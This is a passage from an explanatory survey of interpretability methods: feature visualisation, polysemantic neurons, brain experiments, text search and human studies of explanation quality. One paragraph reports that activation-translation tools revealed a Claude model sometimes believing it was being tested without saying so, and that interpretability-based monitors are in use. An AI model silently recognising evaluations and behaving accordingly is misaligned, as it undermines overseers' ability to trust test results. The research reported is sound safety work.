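OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* later included a test of this kind. It describes a method that collects hundreds of thousands of activations and draws pictures of what many units represent together. An atlas for frying pans and woks showed the expected differences in shape, but it also suggested that the network used noodles as evidence for a wok. When the researchers added noodles to the corner of images, the network was fooled 45 per cent of the time. This showed that noodles affect the network's answer, which the atlas alone could not have established.

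### Do most units mix unrelated features?

The GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars became the standard example of a polysemantic unit. A 2020 article co-written by Cammarata used it this way. Many researchers concluded that single units were a poor basis for explaining a network, and began training additional models to separate the mixed features.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that he and others had misread the evidence. In his new reading, the unit responds to V shapes, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. This reading also predicts how the unit responds to other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata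 revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, through the V shape they share.

Cammarata's case against superposition relies more on retraining the network. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original GoogLeNet were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he found that 99 to 100 per cent were interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix features because they run out of units, the small versions should have more units that mix unrelated features. Instead, their units covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

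For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats a unit's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In an audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks many apparent mixtures arise as a unit's responses extend to related inputs during training. One unit first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of his examples, a unit that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them.

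In 2023 Cammarata and others at OpenAI could interpret only about 5,200 of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, or 1.7 per cent. The Hindustan Times article reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 units from the same model. The units have not changed, so the increase reflects better tools, a different standard, or both. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata says that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

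That last choice is central to the dispute. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A broad enough description will fit almost any group of inputs. A fairer standard is whether the description predicts the unit's response to inputs not used to write it, as "V shape" did for pool tables.

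The AI company Anthropic published separate evidence in November. A unit in a language model responds to certain inputs, and when active it also adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the information that later layers use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined this effect and tested their interpretations by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

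One of their examples shows why the two sides can disagree about the same unit. A unit in the model Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These questions seem unrelated, but the unit promotes the answer "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Activation maximisation and dataset examples (real inputs that strongly activate a unit) show only what a unit responds to, not what it promotes, so they would make this one look like an arbitrary mixture. The 1 per cent figure covers only concepts that a unit contributes at the same moment, so a unit could still contribute different ones in different texts.

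Even if each unit is readable, there may also be too many for people to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units a model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of units fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. Nanda has a related worry, that units with harmless individual meanings could have a harmful effect in combination.

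The older view now looks too pessimistic about what strongly activates single units, at least in recent models. The new results establish less about weak activations. Even Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

### Tests on animals and people

Researchers don't need to check that a synthesised input works for a unit in an artificial network, because the computer has already calculated the activation. They do need to check this for a neuron in a brain, which they can do by running the search on a model of the neuron and then showing the result to the animal.

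In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded activity in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while macaque monkeys saw ordinary images. They fitted a model that predicted each recording site's response from the activations of an image network, then used the model to synthesise new images and showed them to the monkeys. These images typically drove a site about 39 per cent above its strongest response to natural images. They also tried to activate one site while keeping the others quiet, and partly succeeded, even for sites that respond to overlapping areas of the image.

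Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models*, recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and trained a network to predict their responses to natural images. They then used the network to synthesise images and showed these to the same neurons, which responded more strongly to them than to control images. Many of the synthesised images contained more complex shapes than the small patches of blurred stripes that textbooks say these neurons respond to best.

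Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that made a neuron fire strongly, without using a model of the neuron. A generator of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues used turned lists of numbers into images. The researchers showed these to macaques while recording from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They kept the lists whose images produced the strongest firing, recombined and slightly altered them, and repeated the process. They used trial and error because nobody can calculate a gradient through a living brain. Some of the final images resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, while others fitted no obvious category.

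*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) extended the method to people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Shinkle and Lescroart ran film clips through Inception V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and reduced its activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame. They then fitted a linear formula that predicted each voxel's response to the clips from these numbers. The formula acts as an extra layer on the network, so ordinary activation maximisation can run through it. Each search took 2,500 steps.

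The images synthesised for voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for voxels in scene-selective regions contained buildings and streets. The images for some voxels outside the well-known regions resembled bodies, which may indicate another body-selective area, though this still needs testing.

Shinkle and Lescroart then made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person, but only in the face region for the other. In another experiment, they built images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others, and the difference was significant in three of the five regions.

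The scanner study is weaker evidence than the macaque result in one respect. It compared synthesised images only with each other, so it shows that the images were selective but not that they produced stronger responses than the best photographs. It does show that the images work for people whose brain responses were not used to make them.

The example network illustrates why these tests are stronger than looking at a picture. Suppose that a neuron computes y = |x₁ − x₂|, and that a researcher has measured it only on the four inputs in the table. The researcher's model of the neuron is the other function that fits the table,

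ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

A search on this model that starts at (0.2, 0.2) and increases each coordinate by 0.1 per step reaches (0.5, 0.5) after three steps. There the model predicts 1, the highest value it can give, but the neuron's response is 0. The synthesised input reveals an error that the original data could not.

The brain experiments carried the same risk, because a search tends to find whatever raises the model's prediction, including the model's mistakes. A strong response from the real neuron is therefore evidence that the model is accurate beyond the images used to fit it. The fourfold response to a synthesised face in TRIBE v2, described in the previous section, does not provide this evidence because it is the model's own prediction. Even a strong response from a real neuron does not confirm a person's interpretation of the picture, since a neuron that fires at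 a picture with eyes in it may be responding to the dark circles.

### Searching for text

Text needs a different kind of search because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers can calculate a gradient with respect to the embedding, but a step in that direction usually produces a list that matches no token.

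Rounding to the nearest token does not solve the problem. For instance, a vocabulary could have three tokens, each with a two-dimensional embedding that supplies the two inputs of the example network.

| Token | Embedding | Activation y |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| B | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.4 |
| C | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 |

Gradient ascent from token A ends at (0.71, −0.71), as before, with an activation of 1.41. The nearest token, B, is 0.72 away and gives an activation of only 0.4. Token C would give 1.4, but it lies in the opposite direction.

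One solution is to relax the problem by temporarily letting the search use mixtures of tokens. Each position in the text then holds a weighted average of all embeddings, and the search adjusts the weights by gradient ascent. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried several versions. The most successful used Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise and pushes the weights towards 1 for one token and 0 for the rest. The short phrases it produced activated the target units more strongly than the best phrases found by searching a collection of texts. In a network with one part trained to predict words and another trained to predict images from captions, the phrases revealed differences in how the two parts handled syntax.

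The other solution uses real tokens throughout. The gradient gives a quick estimate of how much each possible replacement would raise the activation. The search then runs the network on a selection of promising replacements and keeps those that do raise it. For token A, the gradient is (1, −1). It correctly predicts that switching to B would raise the activation by 0.3, but it also predicts that switching to C would lower the activation by 1.5, when it would actually raise it by 1.3. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is often a large one, so the search has to try many candidates.

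Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) built on such a search in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. Text chosen only to maximise an activation tends to be gibberish, the counterpart of noise in images, so their method also scores fluency, the probability a language model assigns to the text. It keeps a range of results from the most fluent to the most activating. The method worked for single units, combinations of units and output scores. It is mainly useful for exploring how a model responds to slightly unusual text, which a collection of ordinary text may not contain.

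By 2026 language models could also write such inputs. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe what units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B respond to. A second model then used these descriptions to write text that activated the units more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. This is a form of activation maximisation without gradients. It also tests the descriptions, since a wrong description would be unlikely to produce such text.

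### One unit, several apparent meanings

Most work on language models has relied on dataset examples instead of synthesised text. These examples are fluent and easy to collect, but they can also mislead, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. They took sentences from several datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books, and looked at those that most strongly activated a given unit. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, which seemed to reveal the unit's meaning, but the top sentences from another dataset shared a different theme.

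This can happen in the example network, which computes y = |x₁ − x₂|. If x₁ is larger than x₂ in every input in a dataset, the inputs that activate y most strongly suggest that it responds to a large x₁ and a small x₂. If x₂ is always larger, they suggest the opposite. Both interpretations are correct for their own dataset but miss part of the function.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, and partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its internal space. They found the same effect for combinations of units. To guard against it, they recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. The new descriptions of units need this test too, because a theme that holds for one collection of text may not hold for another.

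### Descriptions in place of synthesised inputs

Current work on language models mostly uses dataset examples and automated descriptions. In a second Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected units by their top passages, their automated descriptions and an estimate of which words each unit promotes. Without further training, these units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

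Tigges and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions could predict a unit's activity. A model given only the description could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the unit would be active in a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a unit off and replaced its activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired, and the rest was due to behaviour that the description does not capture.

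Another approach translates the activations of a whole layer, rather than a single unit, into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns activations into a text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activations. In an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, such texts indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so in its answers, and the researchers supported the finding with independent methods. However, a text that allows accurate reconstruction may still contain false statements, because the training does not directly reward faithful explanations. The two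 copies could also, in principle, rely on wording that means something different to a human reader.

These translations now matter more to Anthropic than a complete account of a network's parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-held aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. A complete account has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

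## Do synthesised inputs show what a unit does on ordinary inputs?

Researchers usually synthesise an input for a unit because they want to know how the unit responds to ordinary inputs. If the result is informative, people who have seen it should predict the unit's responses better than people who have not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, expresses this as a number:

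utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it),

where P stands for probability. An explanation that raises people's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent has a utility of 10 percentage points, however convincing it looks.

### Which photograph excites the unit more?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of units inside GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN). Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the stronger activation. To help them, the screen also showed nine reference images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it as little as possible. In one condition, the researchers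 synthesised the reference images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In another, they used dataset examples, which they had included only as a simple baseline.

Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthesised references and 92 per cent with dataset examples. Without references, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Synthesised images therefore improved accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, and dataset examples by roughly 40. Participants were also more confident with dataset examples and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster.

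Borowski and colleagues found a larger gap in a second experiment. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the task online with fewer units and many more people, and again found a larger gap (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

| Experiment | Participants | Synthesised references | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
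| Second laboratory experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Online replication | 260 | 65% | 84% |

The two laboratory experiments also tested possible explanations for the synthesised images' weaker results. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, so a lack of expertise does not explain them. People did only slightly better on units picked for their clear images than on randomly chosen units. Many publications show one synthesised image per unit. With a single synthesised image for reference, people scored about 65 per cent, compared with 73 per cent with a single dataset example.

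The task gives dataset examples an advantage because the two photographs participants choose between are also real images. A participant who sees nine photographs of birds can look for another bird without knowing which part of a bird matters. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want explanations of how networks respond to real images. That is reasonable, but the test does not show whether participants had learned what the unit responds to or had only matched the general subject.

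### Which part of the photograph matters?

The main experiment by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues introduced a task that the studies of MACO and VITAL later used, in which people see two partly covered copies of one photograph. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and placed a plain square where it lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Both copies have the same subject, so matching the subject doesn't help. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's head, for example, should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

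The experiment covered 18 GoogLeNet units and five kinds of reference, with 50 online participants for each kind.

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | about 68% |
| Dataset examples, a mixture of both, or partly blurred dataset examples | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The synthesised images raised accuracy by only about 8 percentage points and had no significant advantage over the alternatives. Two simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered and always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area each gave 63 per cent. Lack of effort does not explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

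In this task, dataset examples no longer helped people more than synthesised inputs did. Part of their earlier success may therefore have come from people matching the subjects of the images, although the two tasks also differ in other ways. Some units were much easier than others, and people did better when the unit's activation differed more between the two copies.

Scores on this task can depend heavily on where the squares are placed. When Fel and colleagues prepared their study of MACO, they first placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment. The less harmful square often landed on the background, and in a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no pictures of the unit were still right 83 per cent of the time. Common sense was probably enough, because all the units stood for whole classes, such as broccoli or peacock. Fel and colleagues then moved the less harmful square to a different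 object or to another part of the same object. The human results for MACO given earlier come from this revised task. High scores, including those for VITAL's pictures, also need to be read with care, because even a score of 95 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do when they see no pictures.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Units in larger networks might be easier to understand, since a larger network has less need to store several features in one unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine networks, using the task with two different photographs. The networks had between 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) and 89 million, and their training sets had between about one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of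 which 76,000 passed the quality checks, for 767 units.

No network's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's. People scored about 80 per cent with dataset examples for every network, although the networks differed widely in classification accuracy. They scored lower with synthesised images for every network tested with both. The researchers left out synthesised images for the vision transformers because they did not think any existing method was sound enough.

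The recipe's settings may have suited only GoogLeNet, which could explain the poor results, so the researchers chose the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. They also made sure that the synthesised images activated each unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They included a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because small, noise-like changes have less effect on such networks. Its synthesised images were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary network with the same design, but dataset examples were still far better.

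The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Such a photograph activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the dataset does, but in a collection of 1.28 million images, about 12,800 others activate it more. People's scores with dataset examples fell sharply, and their scores with synthesised images fell almost to 50 per cent. So even where a synthesised image helps people to recognise a unit's strongest inputs, it may hardly help them to recognise strong inputs that are less extreme.

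The less extreme photographs might contain a different feature from the reference images, which would make the harder task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate groups in the units' activations and found a single smooth distribution. This makes a difference in features less likely but doesn't rule it out, because different features can produce equal activations. In the example network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an output of 1 but activate different hidden units.

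### Comparing the activations layer by layer

Tests with human participants cannot distinguish a misleading picture from a correct one that people fail to understand. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a check that needs no human judgement. If an image synthesised for a "cat" unit explains how the network processes photographs of cats, it should activate the same units as those photographs in the layers leading up to the "cat" unit. They tested this on the last layer of GoogLeNet, where every unit stands for a known class.

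Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For each of two images, it ranks the activations in a layer from strongest to weakest and then compares the rankings. For n activations without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose that a layer has four units and four images produce these rankings:

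| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D | ρ with first cat photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Second cat photograph | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Synthesised "cat" image | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |

For the synthesised image, the squared differences are 1, 1, 4 and 0. They add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

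This number means little without something to compare it with. Two photographs of the same class set the upper baseline, since no synthesised image needs to resemble cats more than cats resemble each other. Photographs of different classes set the lower baseline, because even unrelated images share some activity. Geirhos and colleagues rescale the result so that the lower baseline becomes 0 and the upper baseline becomes 1. In this example the rescaled similarity is

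(0.4 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.33.

The researchers chose ten of the 1,000 classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs, because comparing all pairs of photographs across GoogLeNet's 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. Throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network, the rescaled similarity was close to 0, which means that the images synthesised for a class had about as little in common with photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

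Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, because a synthesised image of a cat need not have the same fine texture as a photograph of one. The low values in the middle layers are more worrying, since *Feature Visualization* describes units there as detectors of patterns and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

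This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the measurement supports. The comparison counts every activation in a layer equally, including those caused by the background, and it compares them position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. Synthesised images often repeat an eye or a beak all over the picture and leave out the usual surroundings, which could lower the similarity even if the eye or beak is what activates the unit. The photographs also differ in layout, so the upper baseline allows for part of this problem. The result shows that the synthesised image produces a very different overall state in most of the network, but the feature in the picture could still be the right one.

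A good result also would not prove that a picture is complete, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. In the example network, the synthesised input (0.71, −0.71) activates only h₁, as the data point (1, 0) does. It is a perfect match by this standard, but it shows nothing about inputs such as (0, 1), which act through h₂. The check is also less informative for VITAL, which is designed to make its pictures produce activations similar to those of real images.

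### What the location of a peak reveals

A better search might produce images that pass this check. Geirhos and colleagues also used mathematical proofs to examine whether any method based on the strongest input could be reliable.

A unit can be treated as a function f that turns an input x, whose numbers all lie between 0 and 1, into an activation. A perfect visualisation would give the user the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. The user must then predict f(x) for other inputs. Success can be judged by three standards, from strict to lenient: predicting the exact value, predicting it to within a chosen error, or predicting only whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest activation. Prediction is reliable for a class of functions if one method of turning visualisations into predictions works for every function in the class.

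| What the user knows about the function in advance | Is prediction reliable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, even one that minimises its error on some data | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No |
| It only rises, or only falls | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known limit | Only by the most lenient standard, and only if the limit is low |
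| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

A "no" in this table means that, for almost every function in the class, there is another function with exactly the same visualisation for which the user's predictions fail.

Two small ReLU networks with a single input x between 0 and 1 show why:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

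| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. A user who knows only this must make the same prediction for both. But at x = 0.5 the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always guessing 0.5 would never be wrong by more than that. For neural networks in general, no use of the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activations.

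The strongest input reveals the direction of a linear unit's weights under some limits on the input but not others. The first section limited the input's length, so the strongest input for the unit 3x₁ − 4x₂ pointed in the same direction as its weights. The answer for linear functions is "no" here because the permitted inputs are different. If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the unit has its highest activation, 3, at (1, 0) and its lowest, −4, at (0, 1). The formulas 7x₁ − 4 and 3 − 7x₂ have the same highest and lowest values at the same points, but at (1, 1) the three formulas give −1, 3 and −4. Geirhos and colleagues note that a different limit or a regulariser can make linear functions predictable from their strongest inputs.

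### How much the proofs rule out

The proofs concern the worst case, which trained networks might rarely reach. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open but point out that very simple functions can cause the failure. Freedman's small networks provide a real example, with the functions |x₁ − x₂| and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For inputs between 0 and 1, both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0). At (0.5, 0.5), the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Training on the same four rows can therefore produce two networks that share a visualisation but give opposite outputs on an ordinary-looking input.

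Further searches would help in this case, because the second function also reaches its highest value at (0.5, 0.5) and the first does not. But they would not solve the general problem, because two functions can share five or ten peaks and still differ greatly close to each of them. Dataset examples pass the layer-by-layer check automatically, since they are natural images, but they too show only where the activation is high.

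The proofs are consistent with participants in the human tests doing better than chance. A person's guesses can be right for a particular unit, but the same way of guessing must fail for some other unit with the same visualisation, and the pictures alone don't reveal which unit the person is looking at. People also know what photographs look like, which the proofs don't take into account, and can guess that a unit that responds to one picture of fur will respond to another. The theory therefore rules out a guarantee for unknown networks, but visualisations could still be a useful clue. Experiments are a better guide to how useful they are, and so far visualisations have hardly helped people with photographs just below the extreme.

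The theory also suggests that pictures should be more helpful for simpler units. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with people's scores for 84 GoogLeNet units. They started a search from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the search changed direction at the beginning. For a linear unit, the direction would not change at all. Units with sharper turns tended to have lower human scores (correlation −0.36). The relationship is modest, comes from one network, and weakened as the researchers included more of the search. They call the evidence preliminary.

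### Causes and extremes

Before any of these experiments, *Feature Visualization* argued that optimisation, unlike dataset examples, separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, photographs that excite a feather detector mostly show birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and sky. Optimisation should add a beak only if the beak raises the activation or the regulariser favours it.

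The search can distinguish an input that the network uses from one that only correlates with it. Suppose that the example network receives a third input, x₃, with weights of 0, and that x₃ equals x₁ in all the data. The dataset example (1, 0, 1) cannot show whether the network uses x₁ or x₃. In a search, the slope for x₃ is always 0, so each step changes only x₁ and x₂, and the repeated rescaling shrinks x₃ almost to 0. The result is close to (0.71, −0.71, 0), which correctly shows that x₃ does not matter.

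The 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether synthesised images help people identify what makes a unit activate. Someone who knows that a unit responds to feathers and not beaks should be better at judging which of two squares, each covering a different part of an image, lowers the unit's activation more. People shown synthesised images scored only one or two percentage points higher than people shown dataset examples, a difference well within the margin of error. Showing both kinds of image together, as many researchers recommend, did no better.

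The experiment may have been too coarse to detect a small advantage. Each square covered 16 per cent of the image, enough to hide a beak along with many feathers. The experiment also tested only one way of making the pictures, and MACO's better results suggest that newer pictures may convey more. There is still no good evidence that viewers gain this advantage from the older pictures, which appear in much of the literature.

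Another reply is that synthesised inputs show extremes that the data lack, as the example network and the macaque experiments confirm. The human tests do not measure this benefit because their questions are only about photographs. Activation maximisation is therefore useful for finding unusual inputs that provoke a strong reaction. But a unit's behaviour at an extreme that never occurs in practice is poor evidence of its behaviour on ordinary inputs, and the results for the 99th percentile suggest that even the extremes among real photographs are a poor guide to the rest.

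### Treating a picture as a hypothesis

A more modest defence of synthesised images is that they can suggest ideas for researchers to test. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using such images to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and advise combining them with other evidence. Whoever controls a model can make its visualisations misleading, so an outside auditor should not rely on them alone.

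The activation atlas that linked woks with noodles was a success of this kind, because a test on photographs confirmed the link. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates the procedure for units in the last layer before the class scores.

The method first selects units with a clear preference, keeping those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least a set multiple of their median activation, usually 10. It then takes the 20 photographs that activate each unit most, crops each to the region with the highest activation, and groups similar crops. Finally, it uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose the two best descriptions of each group from a fixed list. These descriptions serve as the hypotheses.

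To test a hypothesis, the method uses an image generator to draw new pictures from the description. It then measures the activation rate, the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the dataset does. By definition, random photographs from the dataset would score about 1 per cent. For one unit in ResNet-18, a small network, the photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26 per cent for pictures of small round beards and 98 per cent for pictures of curly dense coats.

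For ResNet-50, descriptions from the whole procedure had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the best competing method. This comparison is not quite fair, because the procedure discards hypotheses with below-average rates and the final average covers only the rest. Without this verification step, the average was 73 per cent, still well above 58 per cent, though leaving out units with no clear preference probably made the task easier.

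The test also depends on the image generator. When Ji and colleagues applied the method, the activation rate was 84 per cent for a network trained on ordinary scenes and 75 per cent for one trained on satellite images, which look quite unlike the generator's usual pictures. The best competing method's rate fell further, from 57 to 43 per cent. A low rate can therefore mean that the hypothesis is wrong or that the generator produced the wrong image.

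This work is good evidence for testing descriptions on new images, but weaker evidence for activation maximisation, because its hypotheses came from dataset examples rather than synthesised images. Researchers could test hypotheses suggested by synthesised images in the same way, but there is no comparison showing that such images suggest correct hypotheses that dataset examples would not.

A description with a high activation rate can still be incomplete, because the rate measures only how often inputs matching the description excite the unit. Suppose the hypothesis is that the example network's output responds to "a large x₁ with a small x₂". New inputs such as (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) will all produce high activations, so the hypothesis will score 100 per cent. But it misses (0, 1), which excites the output just as strongly. Ji and colleagues reduce this risk by forming separate hypotheses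 for different groups of photographs. A stricter test would also include a search for inputs that excite the unit but match none of the descriptions, for example by starting from several different points.

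## What does a picture of the first-layer weights show, and what does it hide?

A synthesised input shows where a unit's activation peaks, but it is a poor guide to how the unit responds to other inputs. In the first layer of an image network, a unit's weights are more informative because, together with its bias, they determine its activation on every possible image. They are also easy to draw, because each weight corresponds to a pixel position and a colour. Weights in deeper layers multiply the outputs of other channels, which don't correspond to colours, so most published pictures of weights show only the first layer.

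### Turning weights into a picture

A first-layer filter for colour images consists of three grids of weights, one each for red, green and blue. Drawing software can treat the three weights at each position as amounts of the three colours, but weights can be negative and are often tiny, so it has to rescale them first. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, use a common method that stretches each filter separately to the range from 0 to 1:

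brightness = (weight − smallest weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight).

Rescaling a filter's weights to run from 0 to 1 for display turns −0.2, 0 and 0.2 into 0, 0.5 and 1, which appear as black, grey and white. The weights −0.002, 0 and 0.002 produce the same picture, although their effect is a hundred times weaker. The weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also produce it, but on a uniform white patch, where every pixel is 1, they add up to 0.6, while −0.2, 0 and 0.2 add up to 0.

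Rescaling each filter separately hides both the size of the weights and their signs. A filter that has learned almost nothing can look as vivid as its neighbours, because rescaling stretches its faint noise to full contrast. Using one scale for the whole layer preserves the relative size of the weights, but one filter with very large weights then makes all the others look almost uniformly grey.

The example network, which computes |x₁ − x₂|, has the first-layer filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels, the picture of the first filter shows a white square next to a black one, and the picture of the second shows the reverse. These are the smallest edge detectors. The pictures leave out the biases. These are 0 here, but they matter in the other function that Freedman's networks learned from the same four rows, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Both of its hidden units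 have the weights (1, 1) and differ only in their biases, 0 and −1, so their pictures are identical on a common scale.

### AlexNet's edges and colours

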